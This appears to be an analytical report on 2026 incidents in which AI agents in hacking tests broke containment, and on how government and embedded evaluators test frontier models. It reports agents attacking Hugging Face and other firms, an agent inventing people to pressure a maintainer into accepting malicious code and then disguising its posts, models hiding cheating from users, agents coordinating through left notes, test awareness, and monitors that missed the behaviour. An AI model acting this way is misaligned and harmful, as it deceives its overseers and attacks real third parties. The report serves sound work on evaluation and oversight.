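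Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because it had told the models they were in a simulation. Its later assessment describes two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. When Anthropic's staff replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's restraint may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most replays.

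### What earlier tests of these models had shown

| Model | Part in the developers' incidents | Government test on record | Did it point to the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | Led the attack on Hugging Face | None in OpenAI's account | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 5% of the activity in that attack | UK AISI | Partly |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Entered a security company's systems | US and UK tests of Fable 5, the same underlying model | No published sign |
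| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company in four runs | None in Anthropic's accounts | – |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Attacked one company | None in Anthropic's accounts | – |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacked real systems in January | UK AISI test of the released version | No published sign |

The 5% estimate comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the team's Redwood member.

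In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often left its cheating out of the summaries it wrote for users, according to the trade site Forkast.

The private tester METR gave the clearest warning on 26 June, two weeks before the breach. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software, and that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected these problems and shared them, and it credited the company's extensive monitoring of internal use. But OpenAI wasn't running that monitoring on the evaluations that led to the breach. METR's praise was rather generous, because it had recognised that outsiders can't check a company's monitoring without deep access to its systems.

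On 9 July, two days before the breach, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that the new models had been unable to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. The breach doesn't disprove this, since a different model led it and Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target. But testing one agent at a time can't measure what agents can do together. Hundreds of agents pooled their work in the breach, and METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone.

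The governments' published work on Anthropic's models consisted of capability evaluations and safeguard tests, neither of which was likely to show what a model would do in a broken exercise. Anthropic did test for unwanted behaviour, and when it launched Mythos 5 it rated the level of such behaviour as low, similar to that of Opus 4.8. The company has since conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us". Government testers had less access than Anthropic, so they can hardly be blamed for missing the problem.

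Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs had turned up at random, the chance of seeing at least one in a test of 500 runs would have been:

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

Testers would probably have learned more from a few dozen runs of a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules than from thousands more runs of the usual exercises. Anthropic says it had never tested such an exercise. It later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. This suggests that the behaviour had rarely appeared in earlier testing because the situation was rare, since it was common once the situation arose.

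Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of attempts at the same exercise. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate on the real internet could be quite different.

### UK AISI's own incident

From 25 to 28 July, UK AISI ran 122 attempts at a hacking challenge to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It used seven models, gave them internet access to download tools, and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs.

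In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent files and messages to real people, and left notes offering to cooperate with other agents, which later agents found and used. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

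Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took these actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The gap suggests a difference between the models, but the runs weren't independent, because some agents were using what earlier ones had left behind. UK AISI says most of the activity came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

As at OpenAI, the agents behaved worst when they seemed to have no legitimate way to succeed. In some runs, UK AISI's faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. UK AISI also hadn't told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because it hadn't thought such instructions necessary for models with this kind of training.

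The institute's security team discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. No one had been monitoring the test itself, so the agents had been active for up to three days.

UK AISI published its account on 4 August with a technical report. It had already told GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and to notify the users they had contacted. It also said it would ask METR for an independent review. It changed its own practice in several ways:

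- Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and the institute is adding finer controls on what an agent can reach.
- New monitoring will watch tests as they run and can block actions outside the exercise.
- Staff will check that a task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route.

### Harm before a release test begins

A pre-release government test of any length would not have covered the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. The June executive order's request for early access does not cover research models that stay inside the company. Developers can still offer these models to CAISI, but they are not required to.

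The gap between internal use and public release can be large. In August, Anthropic revealed that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company has no plans to release the model.

However, a model can be dangerous inside a company but much less so in the version on sale. After the breach, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack infrastructure in ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. Both claims come from the companies themselves, but they make it plausible that a release test could correctly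 rate a product as low-risk while the same model caused harm when used inside the company. The incidents therefore don't show that release tests are wrong about products.

Earlier access might not have solved the problem either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had complete access to its own models, failed to act on several warning signs. A government tester visiting in late May might have noticed the agents' messages and, like OpenAI's own team, not realised how much they mattered. Evaluators placed inside the companies would at least have more than one chance to notice warning signs.

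Continuous monitoring may be a better protection than any single test. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though it is easier to catch a failure after studying it. Anthropic found that some of its monitors, which read the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors rated its actions as harmless on that basis. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

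### How secure a government tester has to be

Testers like UK AISI work with unprotected models, so it is reasonable to expect their containment to match the developer's. In July 2026, that was a low standard. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, and Anthropic believed that a partner's environment was closed when it was open. UK AISI's agents did not break out, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

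UK AISI also noticed its incident sooner, within three days. OpenAI took nine days from the break-in at Hugging Face to connect it with its own agents, and Anthropic took months. UK AISI was partly lucky, because the alert depended on an agent sending data in an unusual way. Its containment looks no worse than the developers', but a maintainer with no connection to the test still had to stop an attack. Testers need containment that suits the model they are testing, regardless of what containment the developer has.

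The timing is harder to excuse, because UK AISI's runs began four days after OpenAI had publicly described agents escaping from a hacking test. The institute acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. Anthropic had stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July and found its first three incidents the next day. It lists Irregular and the affected organisations among those it notified on 27 July, but doesn't mention UK AISI, which was testing Mythos 5 with open internet access that same day. A quick warning from Anthropic might have prevented most of what followed. The agreements between governments and developers mainly cover passing test results to the developer, but in this case the tester needed information from the developer just as urgently.

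Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow rules described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should check that the environment is sealed, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor the runs live. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may turn out to be false.

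These are sensible precautions, and several match what UK AISI had already decided to do. But real attackers can use the internet, so a test sealed off from it may underestimate what they could do with the model. And if the developer decides whether a tester's containment is good enough, it gains another reason to refuse access. A government institute can protect itself against a developer using containment as a pretext by having an independent body check it.

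### Were the incidents a success for testing?

UK AISI argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before companies deploy more capable systems widely. The incident gives this argument some support. The institute had never seen a model try to manipulate real people unprompted, and it published the finding within a week of the alert. It then drew on the incident for its simulations with Astra, and Anthropic added similar exercises to its own pre-release testing.

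None of the behaviour was discovered by a test designed to detect it. Hugging Face noticed the first attack itself and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Anthropic found its cases by searching old records after reading OpenAI's announcement. UK AISI's alert came from ordinary network security. Testing created the conditions for the behaviour and left useful, detailed records of it, but the tests were designed to measure hacking ability and would have produced scores even if nobody had noticed the behaviour.

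There is better evidence that the incidents changed what the developers did. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them UK AISI's. Anthropic's own post says more precisely that it paused the higher-risk training environments. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures. The government's contribution to either decision is hard to isolate because Anthropic had found three incidents of its own before UK AISI discovered one. Unlike in Anthropic's three incidents, however, the agents in UK AISI's had never been told that they were offline, so Anthropic could no longer attribute the behaviour to a false statement in the instructions.

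Any assessment of the benefits must also count the harm to people who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in, and strangers received deceptive messages from a British government test. UK AISI said in August that it would audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour it had missed.

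## How much access and time the testers had, and what that lets them conclude

UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its incident in July. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that most of the work could resume only in the week of 1 October. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the pause. UK AISI had tested Astra before the release, but it could not have run every test it might have wanted.

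Test scores are rarely published with details of lost weeks like these, or of most other conditions that determine how much the scores mean.

### What each tester had

"ND" in the table means that the accounts used for this comparison don't disclose the detail.

| Test | Version | Safeguards | Model's reasoning | Weights or internal documents | Time | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US and UK, 2024 | Pre-release | On for the safeguard test, otherwise ND | Visible in the agent's record | ND | "Limited", days ND | Joint report with scores |
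| o1, US and UK, 2024 | Early version | Some planned ones missing | ND | ND | ND | Joint report with scores |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, UK, 2025 | Prototypes, then finished systems | On, with bans off | The filter's, but the model's ND | Internal policies | May to August | Company accounts, few numbers |
| Claude's classifiers, US and UK, 2025 | Prototypes | On and off | ND | Design documents, filter scores | ND | Company account, no dates |
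| Claude Mythos Preview, UK, 2026 | Two successive versions | ND | ND | ND | ND | Success counts |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US alone, 2026 | Public | ND | Available | Weights | ND | Scores and method |
| Claude Fable 5, UK, 2026 | Pre-release | On | ND | ND | "Brief", days ND | Short mention by Anthropic |
| Kimi K3, US and UK, 2026 | Public, but hosted | On | ND | No weights | A week at most, if testing began at release | Joint assessment |
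| GPT-6 Astra, UK, 2026 | Pre-release | Hacking classifiers off | Yes | ND | ND, but too short to finish | OpenAI summary, then UK account |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, UK, 2026 | ND | Hacking safeguards off | ND | ND | ND | Technical report |

The time column has the most gaps, although publishing the number of days would reveal nothing useful to an attacker or a competitor. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the few available figures, for a test that isn't in the table. It found that UK AISI and the private testers at Apollo Research had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is barely enough for UK AISI's quickest tier of testing.

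The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is about 28 calendar days, nearly all of the 30 days in the American executive order.

### Which releases each government tested first

The second table covers major releases of 2026. "None reported" means the developer published an account of outside testing that mentions no test by that government. A dash means the sources listed don't establish whether that government tested the model.

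| Release | UK test beforehand | US test beforehand | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Yes | – | British minister in the House of Lords |
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | Yes | – | OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Yes | Yes | Anthropic's launch post |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (summer) | Yes | – | OpenAI's system card, press reports |
| Kimi K3 (July) | No, results a week later | No, results a week later | Joint assessment |
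| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | No | – | UK AISI's letter to MPs |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Yes | None reported | OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Not confirmed | – | No statement from either side |
| Gemini 4 Argon (autumn) | Under way by 12 October | – | British minister's speech |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (autumn) | Tested by 1 December, order unclear | – | UK AISI's report |

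For Gemini 4 Argon, The Tribune reports that UK AISI was testing the model before its wider release.

CAISI had counted more than 40 evaluations by May but published very few, so the American column is not evidence that it did little testing. But outsiders can't give the US government credit for tests they don't know about, and buyers can't rely on those tests.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for describing how much testers get of three things: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the three into access levels (AL).

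| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers, including from versions without safeguards | System prompt, outline of training topics, design of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; finds obvious weaknesses |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model on the tester's data, see the probabilities behind its answers, and see how the filters respond | Also settings in use and the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Targeted tests, better estimates of ability |
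| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings, and test its filters separately | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | The most accurate assessment of risk |

A tester can have a model's safeguards switched off and read all its reasoning, yet still have the lowest level of access, because they can only enter prompts and observe the output. UK AISI had this kind of access to GPT-6 Astra, according to what it has published. Such access helps testers tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it, but there are so many possible prompts that the result depends on which ones the testers think of.

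Seeing a model's probabilities lets testers measure some abilities with fewer attempts. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. A tester who can only ask the question ten times will get about seven correct answers, but an estimate based on those answers will typically be off by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14, or 14 percentage points. With access to the probabilities, the tester can read the 70% directly from one attempt. This access helps much less with a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of successive choices and on how the target responds.

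Retraining the model (fine-tuning) can bring out abilities that prompts miss, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model could do. This matters especially if customers will be able to retrain it too. With deeper, white-box access, testers can look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately performing badly. As of January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed model.

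Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving testers more access. Detailed probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and leaked information about a filter's weaknesses would help attackers. An outsider could also misuse a model that has no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers accounts that expire, and limiting each person to the access their work requires. They think the leading companies could provide AL2 now.

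The real cases don't match the levels exactly. In 2025 UK AISI and CAISI could see how Anthropic's filters scored requests, which is AL2 access. CAISI could inspect every parameter of DeepSeek V4, which is closer to AL3, but a tester can't learn from the weights what was in the training data or what the company's own tests found. The week testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short even for AL1. The levels are also partly a judgement about how to interpret the EU's code, based on what companies had disclosed by January, so some private arrangements may have been better than they look.

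More access of one kind doesn't fully make up for a lack of another kind, or for a lack of time. A tester who has all the documents but can only prompt the model could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes what the model does. If the same tester gets the full model for only three days, they may not have time to use it.

### The evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a different kind of access, for four private organisations. The agreements cover training and internal use as well as finished models. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from different points in training, and can talk to the staff responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the division of work:

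- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse the inside of models while OpenAI trains them. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings.

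Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Goodfire's work may be the first white-box assessment of a closed model by outsiders, but Goodfire was helping OpenAI's researchers debug a training run, which is different from checking the company's claims.

These evaluators can examine a company's internal procedures, which the government testers mostly couldn't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on such procedures, for example on whether the company monitors a model everywhere it runs. Testers can't assess these procedures by sending prompts to a model.

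However, the first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Giving access for that work doesn't replace letting a government test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, for which the testers may need classified knowledge.

The publication terms are unusually clear, and no government test in the table came with published terms like these. Apollo will issue two reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't remove a finding because it's unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts weaken its case. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

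In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi approves of all four choices but argues that OpenAI has not kept Sam Altman's September promise of access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and doesn't mention that promise. The criticism seems fair, since an employee doesn't need a list of selected models and documents for each project. But the list includes far more than outsiders had before.

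Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Findings from a government institute with one week and no commercial ties may be more believable than those from a paid partner with a year, even if the institute sees much less.

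On 12 October, UK AISI also published guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate models. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute wants to work with industry on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and it draws on work with its American counterpart. It says it isn't trying to impose requirements, so the guidance doesn't give UK AISI or anyone else a right to test a model during training.

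### When testers don't bring out the best in a model

Better access makes a test more informative, but three problems can remain even when testers have plenty of it. The oldest is weak elicitation, which makes a model look less capable than it is.

Even after both Astra models had beaten its hardest cyber range, UK AISI said their capabilities "likely exceed" what it had reported, according to Engadget. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the model could each have improved the results, and UK AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At $168 a run, a criminal group could afford many more runs.

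Underestimating a model's ability does little harm when the result is already alarming. It matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved the range. The model may be unable to solve it, or it may have needed better tools, and testers can't tell which from the number of failures alone.

Short tests further limit what testers can conclude. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't build software suited to the model or rerun a test that went wrong. The AI Security Institute also raised the possibility in 2024 that someone could manipulate a system so that it deliberately fails particular tests.

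The best defence of these tests is that decision-makers often need to know only the minimum a model can do. Some test conditions also make the model more likely to succeed. Testers switch off its safeguards, and in this case the misconfigured router gave it an initial advantage. A test can therefore understate a model's ability and still overstate how much help a particular criminal could get from the product on sale. But even given both points, a failed attack is not evidence that the model is harmless.

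### When the model notices the test

At one setting, 41% of Apollo's samples from GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested. This evaluation awareness reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. Both figures come from the same model at different points in training, so differences between models can't explain the rise. But a single run can't show how common such a rise is, and evaluation awareness doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior.

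It is possible to estimate how much the awareness could matter. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves at a true rate *p* the rest of the time, the testers will observe:

observed rate = (1 − a) × p

If testers observe misbehaviour in 1% of runs and *a* is 20.6%, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.794, or about 1.3%. With *a* at 41%, it is still only about 1.7%.

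But the calculation relies on two generous assumptions. The first is that the model mentions any suspicion that it is being tested. The second is that it is no more suspicious in situations where it would otherwise misbehave. The second seems especially doubtful, because an obvious opportunity to misbehave makes a situation look like a test.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about whether and how they are being tested. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. What a model thinks the test is for may help explain the difference. It might try to get around a warning that it takes to be part of a puzzle, but respect one that it takes to be real.

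The same study provides the strongest evidence that such tests are useful even when models are aware of being tested. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the results could be used to compare models. But a correct ranking doesn't show how often the best model will misbehave. OpenAI carried out the study on its own products. It expects the problem to need constant work, because newer models may easily detect that a setting is artificial even if earlier ones didn't.

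### When the product isn't what they tested

A developer can change a model after the testers have finished. The clearest case from 2026 is GPT-5.5, which went on sale with changed safeguards that UK AISI hadn't been able to check.

Giving testers more time doesn't necessarily help. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the tested version no longer represents the released one. Testers who start early get an unfinished model, but waiting for the finished one leaves them very little time. In UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the tested versions deliberately differed from the public product because their safeguards were switched off.

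Capability findings usually still hold after a model is changed. If a model can break into a network in August, minor retraining is unlikely to remove that ability by September. Safeguard findings go out of date much sooner, because one new filter can block an attack, or one wrong setting can let it through again. Testers could therefore do most of their capability work early and keep a day or two to repeat the main attacks on the release version. CAISI did something like this with Fable 5, when it tested both the old and the new safeguards before the model came back.

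The AI Security Institute suggested in 2024 that testers should test a model again after a significant change, such as letting customers retrain it. The evaluators inside OpenAI may find this easier, since they will see several versions of a model during training.

### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose testers run a model ten times and it never does anything dangerous. If *p* is the true rate of dangerous behaviour and the runs are independent, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

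(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

A model that misbehaves one time in four could therefore pass. With 300 clean runs the limit is much lower:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A quick approximation for larger numbers of runs is 3 divided by the number of runs. (This calculation puts the whole 5% on one side, because a test with no failures can't set a lower limit above zero. The ranges given earlier for Mythos Preview put 2.5% on each side.)

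At a failure rate of 1%, a company that gives a model a thousand tasks a day could see ten failures a day, which may or may not be acceptable. Anthropic found harmful incidents in about one in 23,500 of its old test runs. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, a tester would need roughly 70,000 runs without an incident, which would be hard to complete in a week if each takes hours.

Independence can fail too, as it did in UK AISI's runs in July, when agents used notes that earlier ones had left.

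Running a test 10 times or 300 times gives no information about situations the test didn't include. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's own exercise, but it often launched an attack nobody had requested in UK AISI's. Running OpenAI's exercise ten times as often would have made its result more precise, but it would not have revealed the unrequested attacks.

Suppose the tested situations cover 95% of how people will use a model, and testers have shown that the failure rate in those is at most 1%. They know nothing about the remaining 5%, where the model might fail every time. The overall rate could then be as high as:

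0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

With unlimited runs, the first part shrinks to zero but the second stays at 5%. To reduce the second part, the testers have to try new situations, and they don't usually know what share of real use they have covered. For example, tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in practice, according to a November Anthropic paper described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a dangerous request at first and then help once the user has gradually changed the subject, and testers couldn't detect this from three hundred refusals to single prompts.

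### Which claims the evidence can carry

The evidence is strongest when testers report that a model has a capability. One genuine success is enough to show that Kimi K3 can complete a simulated attack, even if the test was short, access was limited and elicitation was poor. The testers still have to describe the conditions accurately, because taking over a network from a starting point inside it is a different finding from breaking in.

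Claims that a safeguard failed are nearly as well supported. A single attack that others can repeat proves the weakness, even if the safeguard blocked many other attempts. The claim applies only to the version tested and may no longer hold after the next patch. Still, government testers have produced this kind of evidence more reliably than any other.

No test in the first table can support the claim that a model's risk is low. Supporting that claim would require an agreed limit, strong elicitation, realistic situations covering most of the ways people will use the model, enough runs in each situation, and a check of the version on sale. UK AISI found no sabotage when it set Astra to work on simulated safety research, which is mildly reassuring about that kind of work but is little evidence about other kinds.

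Testers can make a more modest claim, for example that a model attacked nothing outside its task in 300 runs of an exercise they describe. A buyer could then judge how closely the exercise resembles the intended use. A buyer can judge almost nothing from the phrase "tested by the UK government" in a system card unless the developer also states which version the testers had, how long they had it, and what they tried.

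## Criteria that would show the testing has an effect

A company that can write "tested by the UK government" in a system card gains some of the government's credibility, whatever the test found. Critics who call joint testing mainly symbolic object to this. They also complain that the testing substitutes for regulation and that nobody has to act on the results.

Ed Newton-Rex, the campaigner who said that an institute relying on volunteers has no teeth, objects that the testing binds no one. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center is more worried that it replaces independent checks. He told the Associated Press that letting companies police their own models, while leaving the government's role unclear, weakens those checks on systems that can do real harm. The same article contrasts the US centre with the country's road safety agency, which publishes its crash data and sets national standards.

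The complaint that testing lets developers claim government approval is weaker, at least as a criticism of the testers, who disclaimed any such approval in both of their 2024 reports. Politicians have been less careful. Howard Lutnick, for example, spoke of approving Fable 5.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, fears that testing would have too much effect. In August 2026 he attacked a proposed regulator that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI" after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line, China would win, and the result would be "pure regulatory capture", meaning a regulator that serves the companies it regulates.

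Sacks's objection applies only to compulsory testing. His concern about a queue is fair, because the small US centre would probably be slow if a law suddenly required it to test every new model. His comparison with drug approval, which takes years, seems exaggerated. Much of that time is spent learning how a drug affects patients, while UK AISI's quickest tests take a week or two.

### What defenders say testing adds

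Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, argues that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones. Scale and the US centre have built one called DualChem, with 600 chemistry questions that they keep private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose chemistry and that the questions cover knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses.

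Scale tried DualChem on about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly. The best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose. Testers who asked only openly criminal questions would have missed this. Scale would like to build more such tests for the government, so Fenkell isn't neutral, but he is right that developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

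Defenders also cite governments' secret knowledge of threats, early warning for ministers and faster fixes. They add that the government ends up with staff who can tell a good test from a bad one. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts making policy in the public interest.

The argument from secret knowledge is the hardest to check, because outsiders can't see what classified tests found. The other arguments are about what people do differently because of the testing, which outsiders can at least partly verify. One of the AI Security Institute's stated aims is "to affect how AI is developed and to shape global policymaking", so it seems fair to judge it by that aim.

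### Eight criteria

Two published proposals cover part of what such a check needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) judges companies partly on whether they state in advance what they will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "release gate". Companies would first share their own test results, then independent bodies such as the government institutes would test the model, and eventually a regulator could decide whether to authorise its release.

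Nobody has published the following eight criteria as a set. Those marked "synthesis" come from comparing the cases.

| Criterion | What to measure | How someone could game it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision rule fixed before the test | A dated document that ties each result to an action | Set the limit out of reach, or promise only to "consider" acting | Stelling and colleagues |
| Documented changes before release | Share of reported flaws that the developer fixed and the testers rechecked | Leave easy flaws for the testers, or count repairs already under way | Synthesis |
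| Delays or restrictions traceable to findings | Days lost or customers excluded, with a document that names the finding | Announce an early date, then "delay" to the real one | Adapted from Belfield |
| Share of major releases tested | Models tested before release, out of all those on a list that an outsider keeps | Count one-day tests, or call the missing models minor | Synthesis |
| Later events that match the findings | Specific warnings that came true, and incidents that testers of the same model missed | Issue vague warnings and quote the ones that fit | Synthesis |
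| Publication of unwelcome results | Share of finished tests published, and how late | Publish small embarrassments and hold back large ones | Adapted from OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research |
| Access that survives disagreement | Whether testers get the next model after a hostile finding | Avoid hostile findings | Synthesis |
| Use by defenders and lawmakers | Repairs, rules and budgets that cite a test | Cite a test in support of a decision already made | UK AISI's stated aim |

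The decision rule matters most, because without one a developer can see any result and then decide it is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe a good rule as a pair of thresholds. If a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level, or the developer stops. For example, a developer might promise that if a model completes a given cyber range even once, the developer will release it only after expert testers have spent 40 hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

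Few companies had written anything like this. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, so overly strict criteria don't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the whole industry without any company breaking its commitments. The scores cover only written policies, though, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

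A delay is more visible than a rule, but it is harder to tell whether testing caused it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, Dario Amodei said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. On his account, then, no test caused the delay. But he had a reason to present it that way, since Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier and investors would rather hear about high standards than about a problem. Companies can therefore understate the effect of a finding as well as overstate it.

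Judging the testing fairly by later events requires a record of the incidents it missed as well as those it warned about. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents that companies disclosed in 2026. In September, for instance, Google revealed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. If a government had tested the same model beforehand and given no warning, that should count against the testers. This method depends on companies disclosing incidents, and Google disclosed these only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

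Use by defenders is the easiest criterion to inflate. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that British officials used frontier AI to find over 400 software flaws in public-sector systems and then fixed them. The Tribune reports more than a thousand across two government pilots. These are good results, but they came from using the models, which a government can do without testing how dangerous they are.

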